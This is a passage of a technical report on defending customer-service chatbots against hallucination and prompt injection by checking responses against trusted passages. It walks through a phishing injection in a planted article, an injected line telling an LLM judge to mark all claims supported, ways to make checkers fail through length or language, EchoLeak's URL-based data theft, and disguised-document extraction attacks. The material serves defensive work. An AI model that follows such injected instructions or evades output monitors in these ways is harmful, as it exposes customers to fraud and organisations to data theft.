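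People overlook changed numbers too. A re-annotated version of *RAGTruth*, the dataset in Sinha's test, adds 3,540 hallucinated passages, and *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) classes 25% of them as errors of number or logic. In one, the source's 95 sick passengers and 5 sick crew became "100 passengers and 5 crew". Staff who label the shop's calibration examples should therefore compare each number with the policy.

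A long sentence can score as nearly identical to its negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about grant funding that "may be available". Inserting "not" before "be available" produced a sentence with a similarity of 0.98 to the original. A version that differed by two words but kept the meaning scored lower, at 0.96.

Developers can train an embedding model to react more strongly to negation. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, did this with 248,000 triplets of an original sentence, a negated version and a hedged version. Training pushed the negated version away from the original and pulled the hedged one closer. The similarity between "Global warming is real" and "Global warming is a hoax" fell from 0.81 to 0.39. But because the training treats a hedged sentence as similar to the original,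 the model might still accept "should" in place of "must". Its average score on a set of retrieval benchmarks also fell from 43.1 to 35.8. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports the same trade-off. The shop could avoid the loss in retrieval by keeping its ordinary model for that task and using the retrained one only for the check.

As the calibration example showed, a threshold that blocks a false sentence also blocks every true one that scores lower. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that this problem is common when software reuses stored answers, because adding a condition to a question can change the correct answer while barely changing the question's embedding.

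Ordinary code can catch some of these changes. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) describes a store of past answers that first filters by similarity, then applies fixed rules to compare specific parts of the new question with the stored one. In a test of 200 questions, 146 should not have matched a stored answer. All 146 passed the similarity filter, but the rules rejected every one. The system still found 47 of the 54 correct matches. The lamp shop could extract the numbers, dates and links from each sentence and compare them with those in the closest trusted passage.

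### Three repairs that failed

Frias tested three repairs that an engineer might try first. One replaces the embedding model with mxbai, among the strongest in the audit. Another feeds both the cosine similarity and the word overlap into a small statistical model, so that the decision can allow for overlap. The third uses an entailment classifier instead of cosine similarity. Frias set the parameters for these repairs on the balanced pairs before testing them on the guard's two collections of rewrites.

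| Repair | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger embedding model | 0.485 | 0.433 |
| Allowance for word overlap | 0.750 | 0.533 |
| Entailment classifier (AUROC) | 0.831 | 0.533 |

A value of 0.5 in any row means chance performance. A separate writing session without access to Frias's other texts or code produced the second collection, and none of the repairs worked there. The allowance for overlap failed because overlap differed between the collections. Faithful rewrites had a Jaccard index of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first collection and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second. An engineer who tested only on the first collection would have deployed a check that performed little better than chance on new text.

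The evidence against the entailment classifier is weaker. The second collection has 30 altered rewrites and 10 faithful ones, and the confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.36 to 0.71, so the classifier could still be moderately useful.

### Entailment classifiers

An entailment classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis together, whereas an embedding model turns each text into numbers separately. Besides entailment, it can report two relations that Datta, Umble and colleagues (2026), in *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions*, define. In contradiction, the premise implies that the hypothesis is false. If the premise doesn't settle the question, the relation is neutral. The lamp shop could use the classifier like this:

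1. Find the few trusted passages with the highest cosine similarity to a response sentence.
2. Give the classifier each passage as a premise and the sentence as the hypothesis.
3. Block the response if any passage contradicts the sentence.
4. Otherwise, pass the sentence if at least one passage entails it, and send it for review if none does.

An accurate classifier would label the 14-day sentence a contradiction of the returns policy and the request for a card number neutral. But the policy can entail a sentence that omits part of it. "It must be unused and in its original box" entails "It must be unused", so an attacker could drop the condition about the box, and a customer who threw the box away would lose the refund. An attacker could also change "must" to "should", since the first arguably entails the second. The shop could also test whether the response entails the policy, but many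 honest summaries would fail that test.

Results depend heavily on the type of error. On 208 scientific claims, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.90 for an entailment classifier, 0.88 for a specialised 3-billion-parameter verifier and 0.87 for GPT-4o, with overlapping confidence intervals. These scores are much better than Frias's result, or Sinha's on plausible errors from ChatGPT. Single-word edits and plausible errors may be harder to detect than the errors in the scientific claims.

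Datta and colleagues point out that an entailment classifier doesn't generate text, so an attacker can't make it carry out an instruction that it reads. An attacker can still look for wording that it misclassifies. Datta and colleagues' own defence applies entailment to retrieved text before the chatbot reads it, so its near-zero attack success rate doesn't show how well the method works on responses.

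Speed should not be a problem. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a defence that uses entailment to find contradictions among answers from different documents, and its filtering step adds less than a second.

### Splitting a response into claims

One sentence can contain several claims, some true and some false. A claim-level check separates them:

1. A language model splits the response into short claims. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs the model to copy the wording exactly, because a paraphrase could silently correct an error.
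2. A program retrieves trusted passages for each claim.
3. A verifier decides whether the passages support the claim.
4. The response passes only if they support every claim. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) applies this rule to sentences and notes that each extra claim adds another retrieval and another run of the verifier.

Splitting also introduces some errors. A manual review in *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about veterinary medicine, found problems in 11 of 120 segments. Most were minor, but 5 slightly changed the meaning. A worse error for the lamp shop would be leaving out the scammer's sentence because a request for a card number isn't a factual claim. The instructions for step 1 should tell the model to keep requests and links.

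Step 2 matters as much as the splitting. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised balanced accuracy by 4.9 percentage points on a dataset that had separate evidence for each smaller claim, but lowered it by 5.2 points on a dataset without separate evidence.

Small verifiers now do this work about as well as much larger models. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. On about 29,300 claims, the model's balanced accuracy was 78.1%, against 77.4% for MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter verifier. Without the rationale, the smaller model's score fell to 57.5%. Both verifiers were near chance on claims that required arithmetic, at 52.2% and 51.3%, and extra training on such claims raised the smaller model to only 61.0%. This weakness could affect sentences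 such as "Your parcel came on 3 March, so you have until 2 April."

Word overlap can mislead verifiers too. When Rao and colleagues trained a verifier by rewarding correct verdicts, it tended to approve any claim that reused the document's phrases. An attacker who copies the lamp shop's wording might therefore get past a verifier too, though probably less often than past a similarity threshold.

Some claim-checking tools are too slow for live chat. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) reports average times from 22 seconds to almost 8 minutes per question with a 30-billion-parameter model. Developers use these tools mainly to evaluate systems offline. A live check would need a smaller verifier or fewer steps.

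### A language model as judge

The verifier in step 3 can also be a general-purpose language model. The operator gives it a claim and the relevant trusted passages, and asks it to judge from those passages alone whether the claim is supported or unsupported. The operator can also list the errors to check for, such as a wrong number or a missing condition.

*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on the same 495 human-labelled claims. Jev, which Lan and colleagues also tested as an injection detector, returns a verdict and a probability but writes no text. The study comes from CustomGPT.ai, a vendor, and its authors declare a conflict of interest.

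| Verifier | Balanced accuracy | Unsupported claims passed | Supported claims rejected | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 73.3% | 23.2% | 18% | $0.05 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.8% | 14.1% | 27% | $8.93 |
| Jev, with Astra for uncertain claims | 74.1% | 19.2% | not reported | $2.92 |

The rejection rates follow from the share of claims each model called supported. The balanced accuracies are averages over 11 datasets, so they don't match the pooled error rates exactly. The models are almost tied on balanced accuracy, but Jev passed many more unsupported claims, which is the worse error for the lamp shop. Giving Astra more time to reason raised its accuracy by only 0.3 points.

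The combined system sends a claim to Astra when Jev's probability is close to the middle. It cost about a third as much as Astra alone, but sending a similar share of claims to Astra at random worked just as well, so Jev's uncertainty predicted its mistakes poorly. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) describes a similar design that accepts a claim if an entailment classifier is more than 99% confident, and otherwise asks a language model.

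These rejection rates are too high for automatic blocking. If rejections were independent, Astra's 27% rate would lead it to flag 79% of legitimate responses containing five claims. Jev's lower rate would lead it to flag about 63%. A shop's return policy is probably easier to check than these claims, which came from news summaries, expert answers and other varied sources, and errors within one response may occur together. Still, the lamp shop would have to measure the rate on its own responses before letting a judge block them. In Sinha's test, GPT-4o-mini had fewer false alarms but missed a third of the hallucinations.

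At five claims per response and 100,000 responses a day, Astra would cost about $4,500 a day and Jev about $24. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written reports, describes a cheaper way to check claims with a language model, in batches of 20 and using only the two most relevant passages. This method costs $0.95 per 1,000 claims, or about $475 a day for the same traffic. It was correct on 77.0% of ordinary test claims and 88.5% of deliberately difficult ones.

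A generative judge is also vulnerable to prompt injection. An injected instruction could make the chatbot add a line to its response telling any later reviewer to mark everything as supported. Restricting the judge to two possible verdicts doesn't prevent this, because "supported" is one of them. Judging each claim in a separate call would help, since the line could then affect only the claim it was part of. The operator could also run an entailment classifier on the same claims and have a person review any claim where the two verdicts differ.

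## Cloud grounding filters and the points where they can block output

Operators can use an existing claim checker instead of building one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell one as a cloud service, and NVIDIA includes several in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit for adding checks to chatbots. These grounding filters estimate how well a set of source passages supports a response. The operator supplies the passages, so the lamp shop could use any of the four products with its trusted reference set.

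### What the four filters check

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, builds its filter into Bedrock, a service for running language models. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes a grounding score, which measures whether the source supports the response, and a relevance score, which measures whether the response answers the question. Suppose the source says that London is the capital of the UK and Tokyo is the capital of Japan, and a user asks for the capital of Japan. "The capital of Japan is London" would get a low grounding score, and "The capital of UK is London" would get a low relevance score, although it is true.

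A simple comparison of numbers would miss the error in another of AWS's examples. A bank's source text sets a 23.99% charge for late credit card payments, but the response gives 23.99% as the card's transaction charge. AWS classes the response as ungrounded because it attaches the number to the wrong charge.

Bedrock offers two versions of the check. In Classic, the default, conversational phrasing and reasonable inferences lower the grounding score, which would cause false alarms like the lamp shop's. Standard allows for both and scores different wordings of the same answer more consistently. AWS suggests a starting threshold of 0.7 for conversational uses of Standard. The same response can score differently in the two versions, and updating the filter's settings without naming the version resets it to Classic. If the lamp shop had calibrated its threshold on Standard, changing an unrelated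 setting could therefore make that threshold unreliable.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes a filter that labels a response grounded or ungrounded, with a slower mode that explains which segments lack support. An optional feature, still in preview, rewrites the response to match the source. In Microsoft's example, which shows the intended behaviour and isn't a test result, the source gives an interest rate of 4.5%, the response gives 5%, and the feature returns "The interest rate is 4.5%." The lamp shop's similarity score missed an error of this kind, the 14-day return period.

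The overall score from Google Cloud's service roughly equals the share of sentences that the source supports. In Google's documentation, a two-sentence answer about the film *Titanic* scores 0.54 because its second sentence wrongly names Brad Pitt as a star. The phishing response, with four supported sentences out of five, would score about 0.8, so the lamp shop should look at individual sentences. The service returns citations for each sentence it considers supported, and the Brad Pitt sentence has none. It can also score each sentence if the operator turns that option on.

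NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* covers several methods. In the simplest, a language model answers yes or no to whether the retrieved passages entail the response, and the program converts the answer into a score. NVIDIA warns that this method depends heavily on how well the model follows its instructions. NVIDIA also supports two models built for the task, AlignScore and Patronus Lynx. Another method generates two extra responses and checks whether they agree with the first, without using source passages. It would be a poor defence against injection, because if the scammer's article stays in the prompt, all three responses could contain the phishing sentence.

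| Filter | Result | When a response fails | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Two scores from 0 to 1, with thresholds from 0 to 0.99 | Replaces the response with a fixed message, or only reports the failure | 100,000 characters of source, 1,000 of question, 5,000 of response |
| Microsoft | Grounded or ungrounded | Reports the failure, and can return a corrected text | Vary by mode |
| Google Cloud | Score from 0 to 1, and citations with a default threshold of 0.6 | Reports the scores and leaves the decision to the operator's software | 4,096 tokens of response, 200 passages of 10,000 characters each |
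| NVIDIA (simplest method) | Score from 0 to 1, with a cut-off of 0.5 | Refuses to answer | 1,024 tokens of output for the checking model, by default |

None of the four makers gives a detection rate or a false positive rate in this documentation, so the lamp shop would have to measure both on its own labelled responses.

### Made-up answers and planted ones

All four makers present these filters as protection against hallucinations, not injection. Three describe separate tools for attacks. Microsoft's product summary, *Azure AI Content Safety*, recommends Prompt Shields for prompt injection and groundedness detection for ungrounded or hallucinated material. Bedrock has prompt-attack detection. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Library* describes a check on the user's input for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its rules.

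An operator who wants to catch hallucinations is likely to supply the retrieved passages as the source, and NeMo can use them automatically. Those passages are the wrong source for catching injection, because the scammer's article would count as evidence. In Bedrock, this mistake can also disable other checks, including prompt-attack detection, because text marked as a grounding source is exempt from them unless the operator adds another marker. If the lamp shop marked everything it retrieved as a grounding source without the other marker, Bedrock would treat the scammer's article as true and never scan it for instructions.

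To use trusted passages instead, the shop can run the filter separately from the chatbot. Bedrock's ApplyGuardrail function takes a source, a question and a finished response without running a chatbot model, so the source can include passages that the chatbot never saw. Bedrock's limit leaves room for 200 passages if they average 500 characters, and Google's service accepts at most 200, so a shop with more would have to send only the closest ones.

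The lamp shop also needs to know which passages are trusted. *AI security defending against prompt injection and unsafe actions*, a post from the software company Red Hat, recommends labelling every passage with its origin and a trust level, such as "untrusted external" or "curated policy". The shop could then send only its curated passages to the filter.

### OWASP's advice

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, does recommend grounding checks against injection. Its advice on prompt injection includes evaluating responses with the "RAG Triad" to identify potentially malicious outputs. The triad consists of three measurements:

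- Context relevance: how well the retrieved passages fit the question.
- Groundedness: how well the passages support the response.
- Question/answer relevance: how well the response answers the question.

The triad should catch crude attacks. An advertisement for a trading app doesn't answer a question about returning a lamp, so it would fail on answer relevance even if a planted article supported every word.

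The phishing response could pass all three tests. The scammer's article is about refunds, its hidden text supports the request for a card number, and most of the response answers the customer's question. Bedrock's relevance check would be especially likely to pass it, because the check splits a response into chunks and counts the whole response as relevant if any one chunk is. The groundedness test can catch this attack only if the operator leaves the scammer's article out of the source.

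The advice comes from the 2025 edition of OWASP's list of risks for language model applications, released in November 2024. OWASP lists the triad among several measures that can reduce the impact of injection, along with restricting the model to specific tasks and using ordinary code to check the format of its output.

OWASP published a new edition in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP now considers it most effective to assume that injected instructions will eventually get through, and to restrict what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. The new edition also recommends grounding outputs in authoritative, current sources, but as a remedy for misinformation. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) is more critical of filters, and describes filtering inputs and outputs by meaning as the most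 common defence against injection, but one that has so far fallen short.

### Where to put the check

A filter only produces a verdict. To have any effect, it needs an enforcement point, a place in the system where a failed check can stop text or an action. There are four main ones:

| Enforcement point | Text to compare | Added delay | What the check can't undo | If the checker breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
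| Before delivering a complete reply | The whole reply | The check, plus the wait for the last sentence | Tool calls during the reply | Retry, then send only low-risk replies |
| During streaming | The sentences so far | One check before each sentence appears | Sentences already on screen | Pause the stream, then do the same |
| Before a tool call | The tool's name and inputs | Very little for a fixed rule, much more for human approval | Earlier calls | Hold the call |
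| Before saving text | The text to be saved | None for the customer | Replies based on earlier entries | Don't save yet |

The simplest point to block output is after the model has finished its reply and before the customer sees it. The program then has the whole response, the question and the trusted passages, so it can use any scoring method. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* places fact-checking here.

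The check is fast. Google reports a delay of less than 500 milliseconds. NVIDIA's *AlignScore Integration*, which documents an older version of NeMo, reports an average of about 45 milliseconds with the model loaded in memory and 220 milliseconds when it runs as a separate web service.

The larger drawback is that the customer sees nothing until the model has finished writing. In Ramakrishnan and Balaji's test, GPT-4 took an average of 3.2 seconds to write a response. With a half-second check, the customer would wait 3.7 seconds for the first word.

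### Streaming

Many chatbots stream their replies, displaying the text as the model generates it. If the check waits until the reply is complete, the customer may have opened the phishing link before the check finishes. AWS acknowledges a version of this problem with Bedrock's relevance check. One relevant chunk is enough for a response to pass, so the filter can't mark a response as irrelevant until it has checked every chunk, and by then the user may have read all of it.

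The lamp shop's score suits streaming better. It is the lowest of the sentence scores, so it can't rise as more sentences arrive, and a single sentence below the threshold fails the response. The program can therefore check each sentence as it arrives and display it only if it passes.

Suppose the model writes the five sentences at an even pace over 3.2 seconds, or one every 0.64 seconds, and each check takes half a second. The customer would see the first sentence after 1.14 seconds instead of 3.7. Each check would finish before the model completed the next sentence, so there would be no backlog. The check on the phishing sentence would finish at 3.7 seconds, and the program would never display that sentence.

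Checking one sentence at a time has some drawbacks:

- "It must be unused and in its original box" is hard to judge alone, so the program should send the earlier sentences to the checker as context.
- Five checks will usually cost more than one.
- An attacker could spread a harmful request over two sentences that each look acceptable.
- If the check misses a false return period in the first sentence, stopping at the fifth won't remove it from the customer's screen.

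Images need particular care during streaming, because a browser can send data to an outside server as soon as it tries to display one.

### Tool calls

Before a tool call, the program may have no reply to compare, only the tool's name and its inputs, such as an email address and the body of a message. Grounding filters are poorly suited to checking these inputs. The shop's help articles don't contain customers' addresses or order histories, so a legitimate email could get as low a score as an email to the scammer.

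The shop can more usefully compare the call with the customer's account, as in the earlier example of the email address, and with the customer's request. In the same post about unsafe actions, Red Hat recommends that tools verify authorisation independently of the model and that higher-risk actions require confirmation or approval. A grounding filter can still help with part of a call. For example, if the chatbot drafts an email explaining the returns policy, the filter can check the body like any other response.

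Looking up an address should add little delay, while an approval takes as long as a person needs to respond. The program has to check every call, including those that only read data. If an injected instruction has already made the model fetch a customer's order history, blocking the email doesn't remove the history from the model's context, and it could still appear in the reply or in the inputs of a later call.

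### Memory, caches and the knowledge base

Some systems save text that the model has written, such as a note about the customer in long-term memory, a cached reply, or a new article in the knowledge base. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026 whats new* (2026), a security company's summary of the new list, warns that an injection stored in memory or a RAG corpus affects every later interaction that reads it.

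Suppose the lamp shop caches the phishing response, and 50 customers ask about returns the next day. All 50 could receive the phishing link without the model running again, even if staff have already deleted the scammer's article. A check that runs only on new responses would miss these cached copies.

The shop should check a response before saving it and record which passages were in the prompt. If staff later find a poisoned article, they can delete all the saved responses that might depend on it. The program can send the reply before checking and saving it, so the customer doesn't have to wait and the shop has time to use a slower verifier or a human reviewer.

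Some information worth saving can't be confirmed against trusted passages. For example, a returns policy doesn't include a customer's preference for phone calls, so the program would have to compare a note about it with what the customer typed. The chatbot should not be able to write to the trusted reference set.

### What to do with a response that fails

Blocking gives the customer a fixed message instead of an answer. This stops the phishing sentence but also withholds the four correct sentences, and every false alarm deprives a customer of a good answer. NeMo's method that compares several responses can instead send the answer with a warning that it may be inaccurate. This is reasonable for a doubtful fact about light bulbs, but some customers would probably follow a phishing link despite the warning.

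Removing only the failed sentence keeps more of the answer. Google's service makes this fairly easy by returning the start and end position of each sentence. It counts these positions in bytes, so software that counts characters would cut in the wrong place after a symbol such as £, which takes two bytes.

Cutting the fifth sentence of the phishing response would leave a correct answer. But if the check wrongly flagged the second sentence and it was cut, the customer wouldn't learn that the lamp must be unused, and the shop might refuse the return. If a sentence did come from an injection, the rest of the response is also suspect, because the model followed the attacker's instructions.

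Microsoft's correction feature could also make a correct answer wrong. If the shop supplied a poisoned article that gave the return period as 14 days, the feature could change a correct "30 days" to "14 days".

The program can also discard the response and have the model write a new one from trusted passages alone. This is much cheaper than writing a second answer to every question. If the check flags 5% of responses, rewriting them adds about 5% to the cost of running the model. The new prompt should leave out both the community articles and the failed response, which may repeat the injected instruction. The program also has to check the new response.

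Retrying with the same retrieved passages would be a mistake. If the model follows the injected instruction every time, and each hijacked response has an independent 10% chance of passing the check, allowing three attempts raises the chance that a hijacked response reaches the customer from 10% to about 27% (1 − 0.9³).

Sending the response to a human reviewer works best when the customer can wait, as with a refund or an email. Few people will wait long in a live chat, and a busy chatbot could produce thousands of false alarms a day. The reviewer should see which sentence failed the check and the closest trusted passage, with any links shown as plain text.

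A sensible default for the lamp shop would be to regenerate a failed reply once from trusted passages and block it if the second version also fails. If a failed sentence contains a link or a request for payment details, the program should also send a copy to staff, who can look for the article that caused it.

### When the checker itself fails

The checker sometimes returns no verdict because the service is down, the request takes too long, or the text exceeds a size limit. The program must then either pass the response unchecked (failing open) or block it (failing closed).

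NVIDIA documents one case in which NeMo fails closed. If a reasoning model reaches its output limit before answering yes or no, NeMo gives the response being checked a score of 0 and blocks it.

A checker is more dangerous when it fails without reporting an error. *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy* (J C, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes such a case. A preview version of Microsoft's filter returned "true" for a text of 750 characters but "false" for one of 751, although Microsoft gave the limit as 7,500. The filter returned an error only at 7,501 characters.

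If "false" meant that the filter found nothing ungrounded, longer responses would have passed without a proper check. One user's report doesn't establish this, and J C was asking whether the fault lay in the service or the documentation. The phishing response is only about 280 characters long, but an attacker could easily ask the model for a longer one.

If the checker fails at random, letting unchecked responses through does fairly little harm. Suppose it fails on 100 of the lamp shop's 100,000 daily responses, and 1 in 1,000 responses is hijacked. Failing open would let through one extra hijacked response every ten days. Lan and colleagues' illustrative penalties are 100 for a missed attack and 1 for a wrongly blocked input. With these values, the daily penalty is about 10 for failing open and about 100 for failing closed. Failing closed has the lower penalty only when more than about 1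 in 100 of the unchecked responses is hijacked.

However, an attacker may be able to cause failures deliberately. An injected instruction could tell the model to write more than Bedrock's limit of 5,000 characters, or to answer in a language that the filter handles badly. Bedrock's Classic version supports only English, French and Spanish. Microsoft's filter accepts other languages, but Microsoft supports its use only in English. Hijacked responses could easily make up more than 1 in 100 of the failures caused by length or language.

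The lamp shop should therefore handle failures according to their cause. After an outage or a timeout, the program could retry the checker once and, if that fails, send only responses that contain no links, phone numbers or requests for payment details. It should block responses that are too long or in an unexpected language. Tool calls and writes can wait until the checker works again, because a late refund usually does less harm than a fraudulent one.

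If the software fails closed, an attacker can plant an article that makes every reply too long to check, which would block the answer to any question that retrieves the article. Staff would at least notice the increase in blocked responses, whereas unchecked responses look normal unless the software logs them.

Configuration mistakes can also leave responses unchecked. In NeMo, developers have to turn on fact-checking for each message that needs it, and the program turns it off when the check runs. If a developer forgets to turn it on for questions about refunds, those answers go out unchecked without an error. The lamp shop could catch such gaps by regularly running a test question of each type, replacing the model's answer with a known bad one, and alerting staff if it gets through.

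## EchoLeak: data theft that can resemble the knowledge base

The lamp shop's check relies on a hijacked response containing material that the trusted passages don't. This may not hold for data theft, because the stolen text usually comes from the organisation's own documents. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a real vulnerability of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and their company's files.

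### What EchoLeak exposed

The attacker only had to email an employee some hidden instructions. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering one of the employee's questions, it could send private data to the attacker without the employee clicking anything. The security researchers at Aim Labs, who found the flaw, report in *EchoLeak* that the attack could leak anything in the model's context, including the chat history, files Copilot had fetched, and the names of the user and organisation.

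Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study based on public reports, dates the fix to May, about a month before the flaw became public on 11 June. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's advisory, which exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces, describes the flaw as fully mitigated and lists no exploitation. Aim Labs reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, but thinks Copilot's default settings had very likely left most organisations that used it at risk.

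Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft's rating was higher because the company judged that an attack could affect systems beyond Copilot and alter some data (GCVE, 2025).

Reddy and Gujral seem to overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. The only known thefts were the researchers' own demonstrations, and similar flaws came earlier. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes one in the same product, fixed by Microsoft in July 2024, in which Copilot put inbox data into a link that the user had to click. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about these attacks, counts EchoLeak as an extended variant of flaws already seen in a dozen products. EchoLeak's main novelty was that it needed no click.

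After EchoLeak was fixed, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) announced another flaw that let outsiders obtain information from Copilot. The description is too brief to show whether this flaw worked the same way as EchoLeak.

### How a similarity check would have scored it

No published test appears to have run a response similarity check on EchoLeak, so what follows is analysis, not a reported result.

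Suppose the company had built a trusted reference set from its internal documents, excluding all email from outsiders. A hijacked response that repeated a confidential paragraph in plain text would score high, like the line the lamp shop's chatbot leaked from the staff handbook. Cleaning the reference set wouldn't help, because the stolen paragraph is genuine.

In EchoLeak, the stolen data left inside a web address, while the rest of the response could be an ordinary answer. If the program removes addresses before it embeds the text, the theft doesn't affect the score. If it keeps them, the long address might lower the score of the sentence that contains it. But genuine Copilot answers also contain long addresses, such as links to shared files, so a threshold strict enough to catch the theft would probably flag many genuine answers too.

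If the reference set contained only public documents, stolen text would score low, but so would nearly every useful answer, since employees use Copilot mainly to ask about internal matters.

A similarity score also depends only on the text, not on who receives it, and no choice of reference set can change that. The employee was entitled to read the stolen data, so a sentence that is harmless on the employee's screen becomes harmful when it reaches the attacker's server.

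### Flagging responses that are too similar

Defences against leaks often use the opposite rule and flag a response that is too similar to protected text. *RAGLeak* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested one such rule, which flags a response if its ROUGE-L score against the retrieved documents is above 0.5.

ROUGE-L measures how much wording two texts share in the same order. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004 to evaluate summaries. It is based on the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If this list has L words, the response has n words and the document has m, then

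precision = L / n

recall = L / m

F1 = 2L / (n + m)

For example, the shop's policy is "You can return a lamp within 30 days of delivery" (10 words), and the chatbot's answer is "Customers have 30 days after a lamp arrives to send it back" (12 words). They share four words, but "a lamp" comes before "30 days" in the policy and after it in the answer. The longest common subsequence therefore has two words, and F1 is 4/22, or 0.18. An exact copy would score 1.

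F1 and recall can miss different leaks. If a chatbot copies a 13-word confidential passage into a 100-word response, recall is 1 but F1 is only 26/113, or 0.23, so an F1 threshold of 0.5 would miss the leak. Recall can miss a password stolen from a long document, because the password is a tiny fraction of the document's text.

Chen and colleagues tested the rule on three small models and three kinds of document: medical conversations, company emails and computer code. They compared their attack with three older ones. One asks the model to repeat its context. The other two use models that an attacker has trained to copy or paraphrase the retrieved documents when a secret trigger appears. Chen and colleagues' attack also needs a model that the attacker has trained, but this model disguises the documents in a form that the attacker can decode later.

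| Attack | Success without the rule | Success with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the context | 3–67% | 0% |
| Trained to copy | 63–100% | 0% |
| Trained to paraphrase | 10–77% | 0% |
| Trained to disguise (RAGLeak) | 58–100% | 58–100% |

The zero attack success rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because Chen and colleagues use the same 0.5 limit to block responses and to count successful attacks. For the older attacks, the extracted text is the response itself, so the rule necessarily blocks every response that would count as a success. Ahmed and colleagues' test of data theft may have the same flaw.

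The result for the disguised documents is more informative, because the rule scores the response before the attacker decodes it and the researchers score the decoded version. The rule lowered this attack's success by at most one percentage point. None of these attacks is an indirect injection, since the attacker types the request or supplies the model. But an injected instruction could tell an ordinary model to disguise its output, and a capable model might do so.

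Chen and colleagues' results also show how often the rule would flag honest responses, although the paper doesn't present them that way. When unmodified models answered ordinary questions, at most 1% of their responses about medicine or email scored above 0.5, compared with 40–44% of responses containing code. Code repeats standard phrases, so two programs that do similar jobs often share much of their text. The models trained to paraphrase scored above 0.5 on only 10–29% of code questions, so for code the rule would flag honest answers more often than paraphrased leaks.

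### When the two limits conflict

If the lamp shop used both rules, it would block a response whose cosine similarity to the trusted passages was below 0.60 or whose ROUGE-L score was above 0.5. Suppose it compares single-sentence responses with the closest passage, and that the staff handbook is still in the reference set. The cosine scores below are invented, while the ROUGE-L scores are F1 values calculated from invented passages:

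| Response | Cosine similarity | ROUGE-L | Lower limit (0.60) | Upper limit (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation: "You can return a lamp within 30 days of delivery." | 1.00 | 1.00 | Pass | Block |
| Restatement: "Customers have 30 days after a lamp arrives to send it back." | 0.78 | 0.18 | Pass | Pass |
| Leak: "Staff may offer 15% off to customers who threaten to cancel." | 0.97 | 0.92 | Pass | Block |
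| Phishing: "To release your refund, confirm your card number at lamp-refunds.example." | 0.46 | 0.27 | Block | Pass |

Together, the limits stop both attacks but also block the exact quotation, which is the most accurate answer the chatbot could give. The quotation and the leak have nearly the same scores, so adjusting the limits won't reliably separate them.

The chatbot can follow both rules by restating policies in different words that keep the meaning. But the rules encourage it to restate more often, which gives it more chances to get a detail wrong. Using cosine similarity for both limits would make it even harder to satisfy both rules. If the shop applied Ahmed and colleagues' 0.85 limit for system prompts to its own help articles, it would block two of the four correct sentences in the original example, which scored 0.86 and 0.88.

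In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used 14 models to test six attacks that extract documents through ordinary queries. They report that making a system more faithful to its documents can also make it leak more of them. A change that raises the shop's similarity scores might therefore also raise its risk of leaks.

In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that similarity in meaning can't reliably separate legitimate use from a leak, because both draw on the same source and differ only in intent. They insert random marker strings into the retrieved passages and stop any response that contains one. A marker will probably appear if the model copies everything, but there is no reason for it to appear when the model quotes one sentence for a customer. They also run a second copy of the model that is supposed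 to output the marker. If the marker is missing, they treat that as a sign that an attacker is suppressing it.

In Chen and colleagues' test, this method cut the success rate of word-for-word copying to between 0% and 12%. Paraphrasing still worked up to 23% of the time, and RAGLeak's success rate fell by at most 10 percentage points. The method might not have caught EchoLeak either, because a model that picks out one sensitive fact can easily omit the marker.

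### Separate sets for public and confidential text

The lamp shop can reduce the conflict by using different documents for each limit. The lower limit would use only public help articles, and the upper limit only confidential text, such as the staff handbook and the system prompt. The exact quotation would then pass both tests. The staff discount would fail the upper limit, and probably the lower one, because no public article mentions it.

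This division matches *RAG Security and Privacy* (2025), which defines a word-for-word leak as a response containing text from the sensitive part of the document store, which may be all or only some of the store. In its example, a medical assistant answers a question about the side effects of radiation therapy and includes details from a patient's records. The assistant can repeat the general information but not the patient's details, even if both came from the same search. Xie and colleagues similarly note that quoting public material word for word, such as a law, requires no confidentiality protection.

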